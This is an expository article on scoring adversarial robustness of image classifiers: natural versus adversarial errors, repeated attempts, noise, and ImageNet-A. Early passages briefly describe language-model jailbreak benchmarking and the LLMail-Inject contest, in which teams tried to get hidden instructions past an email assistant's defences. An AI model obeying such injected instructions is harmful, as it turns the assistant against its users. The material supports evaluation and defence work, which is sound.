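Most recent interest in repeated attempts comes from research on language models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) applies the same formula to attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. For example, a method that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 attempts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report success at several points, so that they can't choose a flattering number afterwards. Both papers warn that the formula may not fit attackers who learn from their failures. It suits the test set attack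 better, because that attacker picks images at random.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is about failures too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so every question has its own probability of a bad answer. Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of questions. From samples of 900 questions, they forecast the risk for up to 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. An image classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture, so an attacker who has found a mistake can use it repeatedly.

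Some real systems limit how many tries an attacker gets. NIST, the US standards institute, sets rules for systems that check identity by fingerprint or face. It counts a stranger who presents their own finger or face as an attacker making a "zero-effort impostor attempt". The system may accept such a stranger at most once in 10,000 comparisons. It must also stop using the fingerprint or face after 50 failed attempts in a row, or 100 if it can detect masks and other fakes. If the attempts were independent, these limits would keep the attacker's chance of success to about 0.5% or 1%. NIST has a separate test for fakes, so a system gets one figure for ordinary false matches and another for its weakness to fakes.

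A penalty for failure has a similar effect. Goodfellow describes an intruder who walks up to a guarded entrance, hoping the face recognition system will mistake them for somebody on its list. If a failed attempt leads to arrest, the error rate on a single try matters, and a low one is a deterrent. If the attacker loses only time or money, they can expect about 9 failures before the first success against the 90.4% network and 76 against the 98.7% one. Attacking the more accurate network is then worthwhile only if the attacker gains more from one success than they lose from 76 failures.

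Neither protection works if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Goodfellow's intruder could buy the same face recognition system, find a mistake at home, and then use it at the entrance. Someone trying to get a faked video past an automatic detector can upload many versions from anonymous accounts at almost no risk. One success is enough, because the fake can then spread widely, and passing the detector makes it more believable.

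The number of tries can also distinguish between defences that attackers eventually beat. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to get hidden instructions past the defences of an email assistant. The teams that succeeded made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier, and 506 against a language model acting as judge. These figures are not simply 1/r, because the spread between teams was larger than either average and the teams adapted as they went. They still show a difference that a final success rate could miss.

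Counting an attacker's tries also gives a more direct argument for including natural errors when networks are compared under perturbation. Suppose an attacker draws random pictures, may alter each one within the budget, and will accept any mistake. The attacker then succeeds on every picture that counts as a failure under robust accuracy, so the average number of tries needed is 1 / (1 − robust accuracy). In the earlier example with ten images, the attacker needs 2 tries on average against network A, which has a robust accuracy of 50%, and 3.3 against network B, which has 70%. Attack success rate ranks A as more robust, even though this attacker needs fewer tries to fool it.

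### Models that change between runs

Gilmer and colleagues took the test set attack as a reason to recommend reducing test error. Goodfellow replied that lower error alone is no defence, since any fixed model with a single mistake is a "sitting duck". Training on attacked images doesn't help, because it leaves r unchanged or raises it.

Randomising the answers helps only a little. If the correct label is not the most likely answer for even one picture, an attacker who finds that picture will get a wrong answer more than half the time. Letting the network refuse doubtful pictures lowers r, but the same arithmetic applies unless r reaches zero. Refusal may also fail on the pictures an attacker would most want to use. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that methods for spotting likely mistakes did much worse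 on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

Goodfellow concluded that a model has to keep changing while it is in use. His simplest example stores every input it has seen and refuses to answer a repeat. The attacker then has to find a new mistake each time, so the error rate under attack can't rise above r on average. No fixed model can stay within that limit unless its error rate is zero. This defense also restores the full difference between the two networks compared above, at 9.6% and 1.3%.

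He did not offer the example as a practical defence. Legitimate users sometimes submit the same input, as when two people receive the same email and both check it for spam. An attacker could also add a little noise to each copy so that it no longer counts as a repeat. An attacker with a private copy of the model could collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and submit each once, for an error rate of 100%.

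Later work suggests that the model would have to change a good deal. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) retrained a detector from a new random start, and files designed to fool one version still fooled another. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) used an image editor to make realistic changes to photographs, such as a new setting. The edited pictures also fooled networks with other architectures, and the same kind of edit often worked on other pictures of the same class.

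Those attacks altered their inputs, but natural errors can also persist when the network changes. All 66 of Guo's networks got some of the same ImageNet pictures wrong, and about 700 of those pictures had correct labels. An attacker who had collected those 700 could keep using them even if the defender kept switching among the 66 networks.

Most research on updating classifiers after release covers a slower kind of change. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers a defender who quickly retrains a model whenever researchers publish a new type of attack. Between updates the model stays fixed, so a mistake that worked once will work again. Goodfellow suggested combining changing models with a limit on how many inputs each user may submit, so that the model can change before an attacker has had the 1/r tries needed to find a mistake.

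## The case for leaving natural errors out: accuracy and stability are different properties

Researchers who leave natural errors out of a robustness score define an attack as a change that turns a right answer into a wrong one. On this view, a natural error is evidence about the classifier's accuracy but not about its stability, which is how well its right answers withstand small changes.

Those who would leave natural errors out also object that reporting robust accuracy alongside clean accuracy counts gains in clean accuracy twice. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), so a network can raise it just by making fewer ordinary mistakes.

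*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes robustness as a measure of progress "orthogonal to performance". The measure is meant for comparing machines with people. Networks are about as accurate as people on many image tasks, but small changes to the images can often reduce a network to random guessing. Anyone studying this gap between networks and people learns little from a score that also depends on ordinary mistakes.

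Theorists sometimes use separate terms for stability alone and stability combined with correctness. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) defines a classifier as "robust" at an input if no change within a given distance alters its answer, whether or not that answer is correct. The classifier is "astute" at that input if the answer is also correct. The share of inputs on which it is astute is therefore its robust accuracy.

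Accuracy and stability can even conflict. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes an artificial task on which any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and any classifier with at least 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A worst-case attack on a classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore makes at least 80% of its correct answers wrong. This weakness would show in the score whether or not ordinary mistakes were counted, so the example shows that the properties differ but doesn't settle whether to count them.

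### Error rates that designers know in advance

The error rates of 9.6% and 1.3% used earlier to compare two networks are real results on SVHN. In *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem*, Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) reported 90.4% clean accuracy for their small network and cited 98.7% as an example of the best results at the time. In an appendix on the test set attack, they asked whether the lower accuracy makes their network less secure, as Gilmer and colleagues had suggested.

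Galloway and colleagues think ordinary mistakes should not count as adversarial, because designers know the test error before they release a network. They can tell users about it and reduce it, for instance by collecting more data. Designers have no such control over adversarial failures, which affect the great majority of valid inputs. In critical uses, Galloway and colleagues worry mainly that a network will behave differently after release than it did during design. They add that nobody should use a network in a security-sensitive application if its accuracy is too low for the job. On this view, robustness should be compared only among networks that are already accurate enough.

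Their main experiment also separates accuracy from stability. They trained the network once with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and once without. On 1,000 test images, accuracy was about 90% with weight decay and 94% without it. They then attacked both versions and measured how much information the answers still carried about the true digit. Perfect answers would carry 3.2 bits.

One attack pushed each digit towards the next one up. The version with weight decay fell by about 0.50 bits, from 2.50 to a low of about 2, and the other fell by about 0.75 bits, from 2.75 to about the same low. The version with weight decay looks more robust if we compare the size of the fall, but no better if we compare the lowest level reached. The same problem arises in choosing between attack success rate and robust accuracy.

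Other evidence in the paper favours the less accurate version more clearly. It lost information more gradually as the attack grew stronger. Galloway and colleagues also started from random noise and altered the image until each version was fully confident that it showed a particular digit. The images made for the version with weight decay clearly showed digits, while those made for the other were still mostly noise.

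The argument about known error rates is weaker than the experiment. A designer who knows that a network gets 9.6% of pictures wrong still doesn't know which pictures those will be, and an attacker who finds one can keep using it. The error rate may also change after release. Galloway and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points on new images drawn from the original source. The gap between their network and the 98.7% one is 8.3 points, which is within that range. They take the study as a reason to distrust small gains in accuracy, but it also undermines the claim that designers know their error rate.

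### How often an attacker is present

Goodfellow's dissent from his co-authors in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues leads to a way of weighing the two properties against each other. He thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker will appear, and too pessimistic to assume that one is always there. If a share p of a network's inputs comes from attackers, its expected accuracy is

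(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

The paper applies this to adversarial logit pairing (ALP), a defence for ImageNet networks from *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018). ALP trains a network on both attacked images and the originals, and penalises it when its label scores for the two differ. With an attack budget of 16/255, four times the usual limit for ImageNet, an undefended network got 0.7% of attacked images right and the ALP network got 27.9%. The ALP network's clean accuracy fell slightly, to 72%.

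According to Gilmer and colleagues, ALP is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold implies that the undefended network has a clean accuracy of about 74.1%. Compared with that network, ALP loses about 2.08 points on ordinary images and gains 27.2 on attacked ones, so the break-even rate is 2.08 / (2.08 + 27.2) = 7.1%.

| Share of inputs from attackers | Expected accuracy, undefended | Expected accuracy, ALP |
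|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.1% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| 7.1% | 68.9% | 68.9% |
| 20% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| 50% | 37.4% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 0.7% | 27.9% |

Kannan and colleagues also tested a network trained on a mixture of attacked and unaltered images. Its accuracy under attack was 3.9%, higher than with no defence, and its clean accuracy was higher than ALP's, but it is not the best of the three at any value of p. At p = 7.1%, where the other two tie, its clean accuracy would have had to be about 73.8% to match them.

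The break-even point depends on the dataset as well as the defence. Kannan and colleagues report that, on SVHN, ALP was 0.7 points less accurate than the plain mixture on clean inputs and 2.5 points more accurate under attack. ALP is therefore more accurate overall only if attackers supply more than 22% of the inputs.

Substituting the identity for robust accuracy turns the formula into

expected accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − p × attack success rate).

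Natural errors reduce expected accuracy whether or not an attacker is present, whereas the attack success rate matters only in proportion to p. This is a good reason to report the two figures separately, since the right p differs between users, but it does not justify ranking networks by attack success rate alone. In the earlier ten-image example, at a budget of 2.5, network B had higher clean and robust accuracy than network A, so B is the better choice for every p, even though A has the lower attack success rate.

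A stronger attack later undermined the 7.1% threshold. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked a released ALP network with up to 1,000 steps, where Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10, and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their figures came from other, unreleased networks. If the released network lost the same 2.08 points of clean accuracy, and the undefended one got nothing right under the stronger attack, ALP would be worth using only if attackers supplied more than about 78% of all inputs.

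Such a calculation is only as reliable as the attack behind it. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to compare new defences with the corrected figures for old ones. For example, if a defence was first reported as 99% accurate under attack and later work reduced that to 80%, researchers should compare new defences with the 80% figure.

### Recent studies that keep only correct answers

Several recent evaluations leave natural errors out for more practical reasons. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested nine defended ImageNet networks against black-box attacks, where the attacker can't see the network's weights. It uses attack success rate, which leaves out natural errors, because the networks differ in clean accuracy, and those differences would affect robust accuracy as much as the networks' "intrinsic robustness" does.

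Three of their networks show how large that effect can be. All three are ResNets, a common family of deep convolutional networks, with the same type of defensive training. The largest has a robust accuracy of 38.1% and the smallest 25.3%, so the largest scores about 1.5 times as high. A standard set of strong attacks succeeds 42.9% of the time against the largest and 50.5% against the smallest, so the attacks fail only about 1.15 times as often against the largest. If those rates cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, most of the gap in robust accuracy comes from clean accuracy.

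That condition is uncertain because Djilani and colleagues' formula counts every changed prediction on every image. Read literally, the formula follows the prediction-change definition and leaves natural errors in the score.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues needed a measure they could compare across 192 networks, which spanned four architectures, several defences and image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels across. They fixed the attack success rate at 90% and looked for the smallest distortion that achieved it. If they had counted natural errors as successes, the share of correct answers an attacker had to change would have depended on the network's clean accuracy. To reach 90%, the attacker would have to change 83% of the correct answers for a network with 60% clean accuracy, and 89% for one with 90% clean accuracy.

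Some studies use measurements that don't apply to natural errors. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of a 20-step attack on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One measurement was the step at which the network first gave a wrong answer, which has no meaning for an image the network misclassified before the attack began. Durgule therefore analysed 3,000 initially correct images per network, but computed robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images.

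The attack success rates below follow from Durgule's accuracies. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images only | 91.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| With attacks of up to 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 15.2% |
| With attacks of up to 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 10.9% |

The most accurate of the three networks is the easiest to attack. Robust accuracy and attack success rate rank the networks in the same order, but the gap between the two defended networks is 2.3 points in robust accuracy and 4.3 in attack success rate. The gap in robust accuracy is smaller because the more stable network makes more natural errors, which lower its score on that measure.

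### A different set of images for each network

A serious drawback of leaving natural errors out is that each network is then tested on a different set of images, namely those it classifies correctly. A weak network is tested only on images that are easy for it, while a better one is also tested on harder images, which an attacker may need to change only slightly to cause an error.

A useless classifier can get a perfect score if only stability is measured. A program that answers "truck" to every CIFAR-10 picture is right on one image in ten, but no change to a picture can alter its answer, so its attack success rate is zero. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) notes that only a constant classifier can be stable around every possible input. It recommends measuring astuteness instead, which requires the answer to be correct as well as stable, so the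 truck program scores only 10%.

The truck program would fool nobody, but the same effect can mislead in a more ordinary comparison. Suppose two networks are tested on 60 easy images, 25 harder ones and 15 that both get wrong.

| | Older network | Newer network |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images right before the attack | 60 | 60 |
| Easy images spoiled by the attack | 12 (20%) | 9 (15%) |
| Harder images right before the attack | 0 | 25 |
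| Harder images spoiled by the attack | none to spoil | 15 (60%) |
| Attack success rate | 12/60 = 20% | 24/85 = 28% |
| Robust accuracy | 48% | 61% |

The newer network is more stable on the images that both networks classify correctly, yet it has the higher attack success rate. This is because it classified 25 extra images correctly, and the attack succeeded on most of them. If it had misclassified those 25 before the attack, its attack success rate would have been 15%.

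The example assumes that the extra images are fragile. That is plausible, since a network that only just gets an image right should be easier to push into a mistake, but it is less clear how large the effect is in real comparisons. The results of Djilani and colleagues are compatible with it. The smallest of their three ResNets has the lowest robust accuracy, but 11 of the 14 black-box attacks succeeded less often against it than against the middle one. They don't attribute this to the selection of images. Another possible explanation is that the attacks suited the middle network better, since most of them were designed on a larger ResNet and then tried on the others.

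Low clean accuracy also leaves few images to test. With 1,000 test images and a true attack success rate of 30%, the margin of error is about 3 points for a network with 90% clean accuracy and about 9 points for one with 10%. Durgule avoided this problem by using the same number of correctly classified images for each network, and all the networks had clean accuracies between 84% and 92%. He warns that when a network gets very few images right, measurements of an attack's progress may look smooth and stable without reflecting any robustness.

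Defenders of attack success rate reply that researchers should report clean accuracy next to it. Doing so would rule out the truck program, which is only 10% accurate, and would let readers work out robust accuracy from the two figures. But it doesn't fix the comparison in the table. If the older network has a clean accuracy of 60% and an attack success rate of 20%, and the newer one has 85% and 28%, a reader can't tell whether the newer network is less stable or was just attacked on harder images because it classified more of them correctly.

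Carlini and colleagues observe that papers often require the original image to be correctly classified, though this varies, and they don't choose between the two conventions. They do insist that papers report clean accuracy, and they list omitting it among the flaws that can invalidate a claim of robustness. They write that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and their consequences mild.

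A network that can refuse to answer could avoid many successful attacks by rejecting every doubtful picture, including ordinary ones. They therefore also ask researchers to show how such a network's accuracy on clean images falls as it refuses more readily.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget. Dividing the accuracy at any budget by the accuracy at a budget of zero gives the share of initially correct answers that stay correct, so a reader can get either score from one graph. The graph doesn't show which images each network got right, so correcting for the selection effect still requires results for individual images.

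## The view that natural and adversarial errors have one cause

A third position is that the distinction between natural and adversarial errors, which the other two assume, matters less than it seems. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start from the error set, which contains all possible images that a classifier gets wrong. A natural error is a test image in this set, and an adversarial example is an image in the set that lies close to a correctly classified one. On this view, the size of the error set and its distance from ordinary images matter more than whether an error is called natural or adversarial.

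The evidence comes from mistakes on noisy images. Gaussian noise of width σ changes every number in an image by a separate random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Nobody chooses the noise to fool the network, but it still causes errors. Ford and colleagues argue that these errors predict how close the nearest adversarial example is.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

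Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, and the edge of the error set near that image is flat, like a wall at distance d. Noise pushes the image in thousands of directions at once, but only the push straight towards the wall matters. That push is a single draw from a bell curve of width σ, however many numbers the image contains. The noisy image is an error if the draw is larger than d. The probability of this is

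μ = Φ(−d/σ),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a draw from a bell curve of width 1 falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

If a network misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of about 0.23 (0.1 × 2.33, since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33). The noise typically has a Euclidean length of σ√n, where n is the count of numbers in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54. A random change of this length is harmless 99 times in 100, yet a well-chosen change 24 times shorter causes a mistake. If the image had only three numbers, the typical length of the noise would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. The gap that makes adversarial examples look so strange therefore comes from the number of dimensions.

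Making errors in noise rarer moves the wall back very slowly.

| Share of noisy copies misclassified at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. A network with a flat decision boundary could withstand all perturbations within that limit on a given image only if it misclassified fewer than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of the image.

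### How well real networks fit the formula

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured both sides of the formula on five networks. Three were CIFAR-10 networks, one trained normally, one trained on noisy images and one that Mądry's group trained on attacked images. The other two were ImageNet networks, one trained normally and one on noisy images. For each test image, the team found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent.

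Most images fell close to the line that a flat boundary would produce. The network trained on attacked images deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicts. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so it could not measure larger distances.

One example shows how loosely the formula can fit. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack aimed at any wrong label found an error at 0.024. If the boundary there were flat, about 38% of the noisy copies would have crossed it.

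The assumption of flatness matters because, without it, the nearest errors could form a shell 5.7 away from an image and still catch about 1% of its noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Ford and colleagues have a result that doesn't assume flatness, but it concerns distances from the noisy copies, not from the original image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s, implies that if a share μ of the noisy copies are errors (and μ is below one half), then at least half of all the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. No classifier can make the median distance larger than this, and one with a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly. All five networks came close to it. Training on attacked images did move errors further from the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures, mainly because it made errors in noise rarer.

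MNIST is the exception. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists small changes to each pixel very well, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. When random black and white specks replaced some of the pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. Mądry's network had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but doesn't help much against larger ones.

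### The concentric spheres

A more ambitious version of the one-cause view links adversarial examples directly to ordinary test error, with no added noise. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves such a link for an artificial task. The classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on, where the spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 and lie in 500 dimensions.

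A network trained on 50 million points classified 20 million test points without an error. An attack that could only move points along their sphere, so that the right answer never changed, still found errors. The nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The theorem explains why even very rare errors are so close. Let p be the accuracy on the inner sphere and n the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

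Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

In the proof, a fixed amount of error is farthest from the rest of the sphere when it forms a cap around one pole. But in high dimensions almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever pole is chosen, so even a cap covering 1% of the surface must reach nearly to the equator. In 500 dimensions, the average distance from a point on the sphere to this cap is only about 0.10. Cutting the error to one in a million raises the average distance to about 0.21.

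Gilmer and colleagues trained three architectures on the task, ranging from a network with a single hidden layer to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. At every error rate they could measure, the nearest errors for all three were about as far away as the theorem allows. If the same held for photographs, the network with fewer natural errors would also be the more robust one, so a comparison of architectures would hardly need an attack.

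The proof holds for any classifier, but it requires data points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere and distances that are Euclidean. Photographs are spread very unevenly. They differ greatly in a few directions, such as overall brightness, and barely at all in most others. Errors can therefore be concentrated at the far end of a direction in which images vary a lot, well away from the other images.

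Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST. They sliced off 1% of the digits along the direction of greatest variation, and the average digit was 6.59 away from the slice. Real networks don't do so well, but they differ widely:

| | Natural errors | Average distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|---|
| Slice along the direction of greatest variation | 1% | 6.59 |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.3 |
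| Network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.4% | 5.0 |

The network with twice as many natural errors has errors that are almost four times as far away. The 5.0 is probably somewhat too high, since attacks don't always find the nearest error. Even so, the theorem's conclusion for the spheres, that robustness can increase only if errors decrease, clearly doesn't hold here.

The spheres result does not carry over to colour photographs either. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021), Prescott, Zhang and Evans looked for a set containing about 5% of CIFAR-10 images with as few other images as possible within 8/255 of it. The best set they found held 5.2% of the test images, and including its near neighbours raised this only to 6.3%. An earlier search in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) had reached 18.1%. On SVHN, with changes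 of up to 0.01 per pixel value, the share rose from 5.2% to 5.6%. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 5% natural errors could thus in principle have a robust accuracy of almost 94%, though Prescott and colleagues show only that such a classifier exists and note that it may be impossible to train. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) also proves that robust classifiers exist when most images of each class sit in small regions, well separated from those of other classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore doubts that the spheres result can explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

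### When accuracy and robustness move in opposite directions

Trained networks provide the clearest evidence against a direct link between natural and adversarial errors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* compares three ways of training the same CIFAR-10 architecture, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The attack success rates in the last column can be calculated from the other two columns.

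| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unaltered | 92.2% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Half unaltered, half attacked | 84.7% | 37.6% | 55.7% |
| All attacked | 79.6% | 41.9% | 47.3% |

The network with the fewest natural errors has no robustness, and each increase in robustness adds natural errors. Some training methods let the designer choose the balance. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated natural errors from those that an attack causes, much as Suggala and colleagues did. Their defence, TRADES, balances the two during training. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes another method, in which increasing a single setting lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy.

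The artificial task behind the 99% and 19% figures quoted earlier suggests a reason for the trade-off. Each input has one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time and is too large for the attacker to reverse. It also has many weak clues, each barely better than chance. Adding up the weak clues gives an almost perfect answer, so ordinary training relies on them. But a tiny shift in every weak clue reverses their total, and the classifier is then almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. Training on attacked images makes a network rely more on strong clues, so it loses some correct answers that depended on the weak ones.

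Recent defended networks still have much lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended networks from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. Under the usual limits on the change to each pixel value, the defended networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.3%, while the best ordinary network reached 99.5% clean accuracy.

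Among defended networks, though, clean accuracy and robustness tend to improve together. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's collection have an average clean accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. On ImageNet the figures are 77.9% and 73.1%. Larger networks and extra training data could account for this, since they can help with both kinds of error. Clean accuracy is thus a poor guide to which of two networks is more robust when only one is defended, and a somewhat better guide when both are.

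Ford and colleagues reply that none of this contradicts their claim, which is about errors on noisy images. Training on adversarial images lowers accuracy on unaltered images but raises it on noisy ones, as their formula predicts. The reply is fair, but it considerably narrows the view that both kinds of error have one cause. Adversarial errors are closely tied to errors on noisy images, but much more loosely to errors on unaltered test images, which are the subject of the scoring dispute.

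### Regions that fill almost the whole space of images

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026), Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli try to explain how an error set can be close to nearly every photograph and yet contain so few photographs. They study the region of images that a network assigns to each label. The region for "cat", for example, contains every possible image that the network calls a cat with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the noise until the network's confidence passes 90%. For an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise to a person.

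They then estimate how many dimensions the region fills. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, the ratio was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network's regions and about 20 for real photographs.

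A region that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every image, including photographs of other things. Salvatore and colleagues show this with a simplified model that treats the region as an ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072, its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. Natural errors can stay rare as the region grows, because photographs occupy so little of the space that a network can label nearly all of them correctly and still be wrong almost everywhere around them.

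This explanation predicts that more robust networks have regions of lower dimension. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, although even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. Some samples looked recognisably like a horse, dog or deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the labels with the lowest dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues contrast their account with explanations based on the number of dimensions in the image or the data, which a designer can't change, whereas the dimension of a network's regions depends on training.

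However, each sample starts as random noise, which varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a region is very close to every starting point, the samples barely move and keep the dimension of the noise. A high participation ratio may then be partly a result of the region's closeness rather than an independent cause of it, which would make the correlation between distance and dimension across the 18 networks less surprising. That correlation also can't establish that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

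### Noise as a measure between clean and worst-case error

If natural and adversarial errors have one cause, researchers comparing architectures have reason to measure the error rate in noise alongside the usual scores. When the noise level σ is 0, this is the natural error rate. As σ grows, it reflects more of the error set around each image, without a search for the worst point. Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) recommend this test in the published version of their paper because researchers can compute it by adding random noise and counting mistakes.

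A defence is also less likely to pass a test on noisy images by accident. Some defences only hide the gradient information that an attack needs, so the attack fails even though the errors remain. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including image compression and random resizing. None of these defences reduced errors on noisy images.

Testing on noise can't replace testing with attacks, because training can improve a network's resistance to one more than the other. Training on noisy images did more to reduce errors in noise, while training on attacked images did more to increase the distance from an image to the nearest error. Results also depend on the kind of corruption. The accuracies below are for three CIFAR-10 networks, averaged over five levels of severity. Shot noise resembles the grain in a photograph taken in poor light.

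| Corruption | Trained on unaltered images | Trained on attacked images | Trained on mild Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Altered contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average of all types tested | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

An average over many corruptions, which some benchmarks scale by AlexNet's error rates, can therefore hide large differences. These corruptions also don't cover the unaltered but unusual photographs in collections such as ImageNet-A.

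Measuring errors in noise still requires a choice about how to count natural errors. A network that misclassifies 43% of clean photographs will usually misclassify at least as many noisy ones, so a raw error rate in noise penalises an AlexNet for its natural errors, just as robust accuracy does. When Ford and colleagues recorded the noise level σ at which each image's error rate reached 1%, they gave images that were already misclassified a σ of zero. Anyone comparing two architectures this way has to report the error rate at σ = 0 or test only images that both networks classify correctly without noise.

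Small technical details can matter as much as the choice of score. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network trained on noisy images under the most severe Gaussian noise. It got 57% of images right when they added the noise themselves, and 10% on the benchmark's published copies, which had the same kind of noise but were saved as compressed JPEG files.

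## Test sets built from images that a classifier got wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) searched for unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, misclassified. They published 7,500 of them as a test set, ImageNet-A, and called them "natural adversarial examples".

### Collecting ImageNet-A

The team chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out those that are easily confused. Mistaking one breed of terrier for another is forgivable, but mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is not. They then worked in four steps:

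1. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled with one of the 200 classes.
2. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. If either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, they discarded the photograph.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, because some, such as Persian cat for lynx, were very common.
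4. They picked out by hand the clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the team started with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the two networks left 8,925, and the limit on repeated confusions reduced that to 1,452. The team picked 80 of those, about one in a thousand of the original photographs. They estimate that people classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly.

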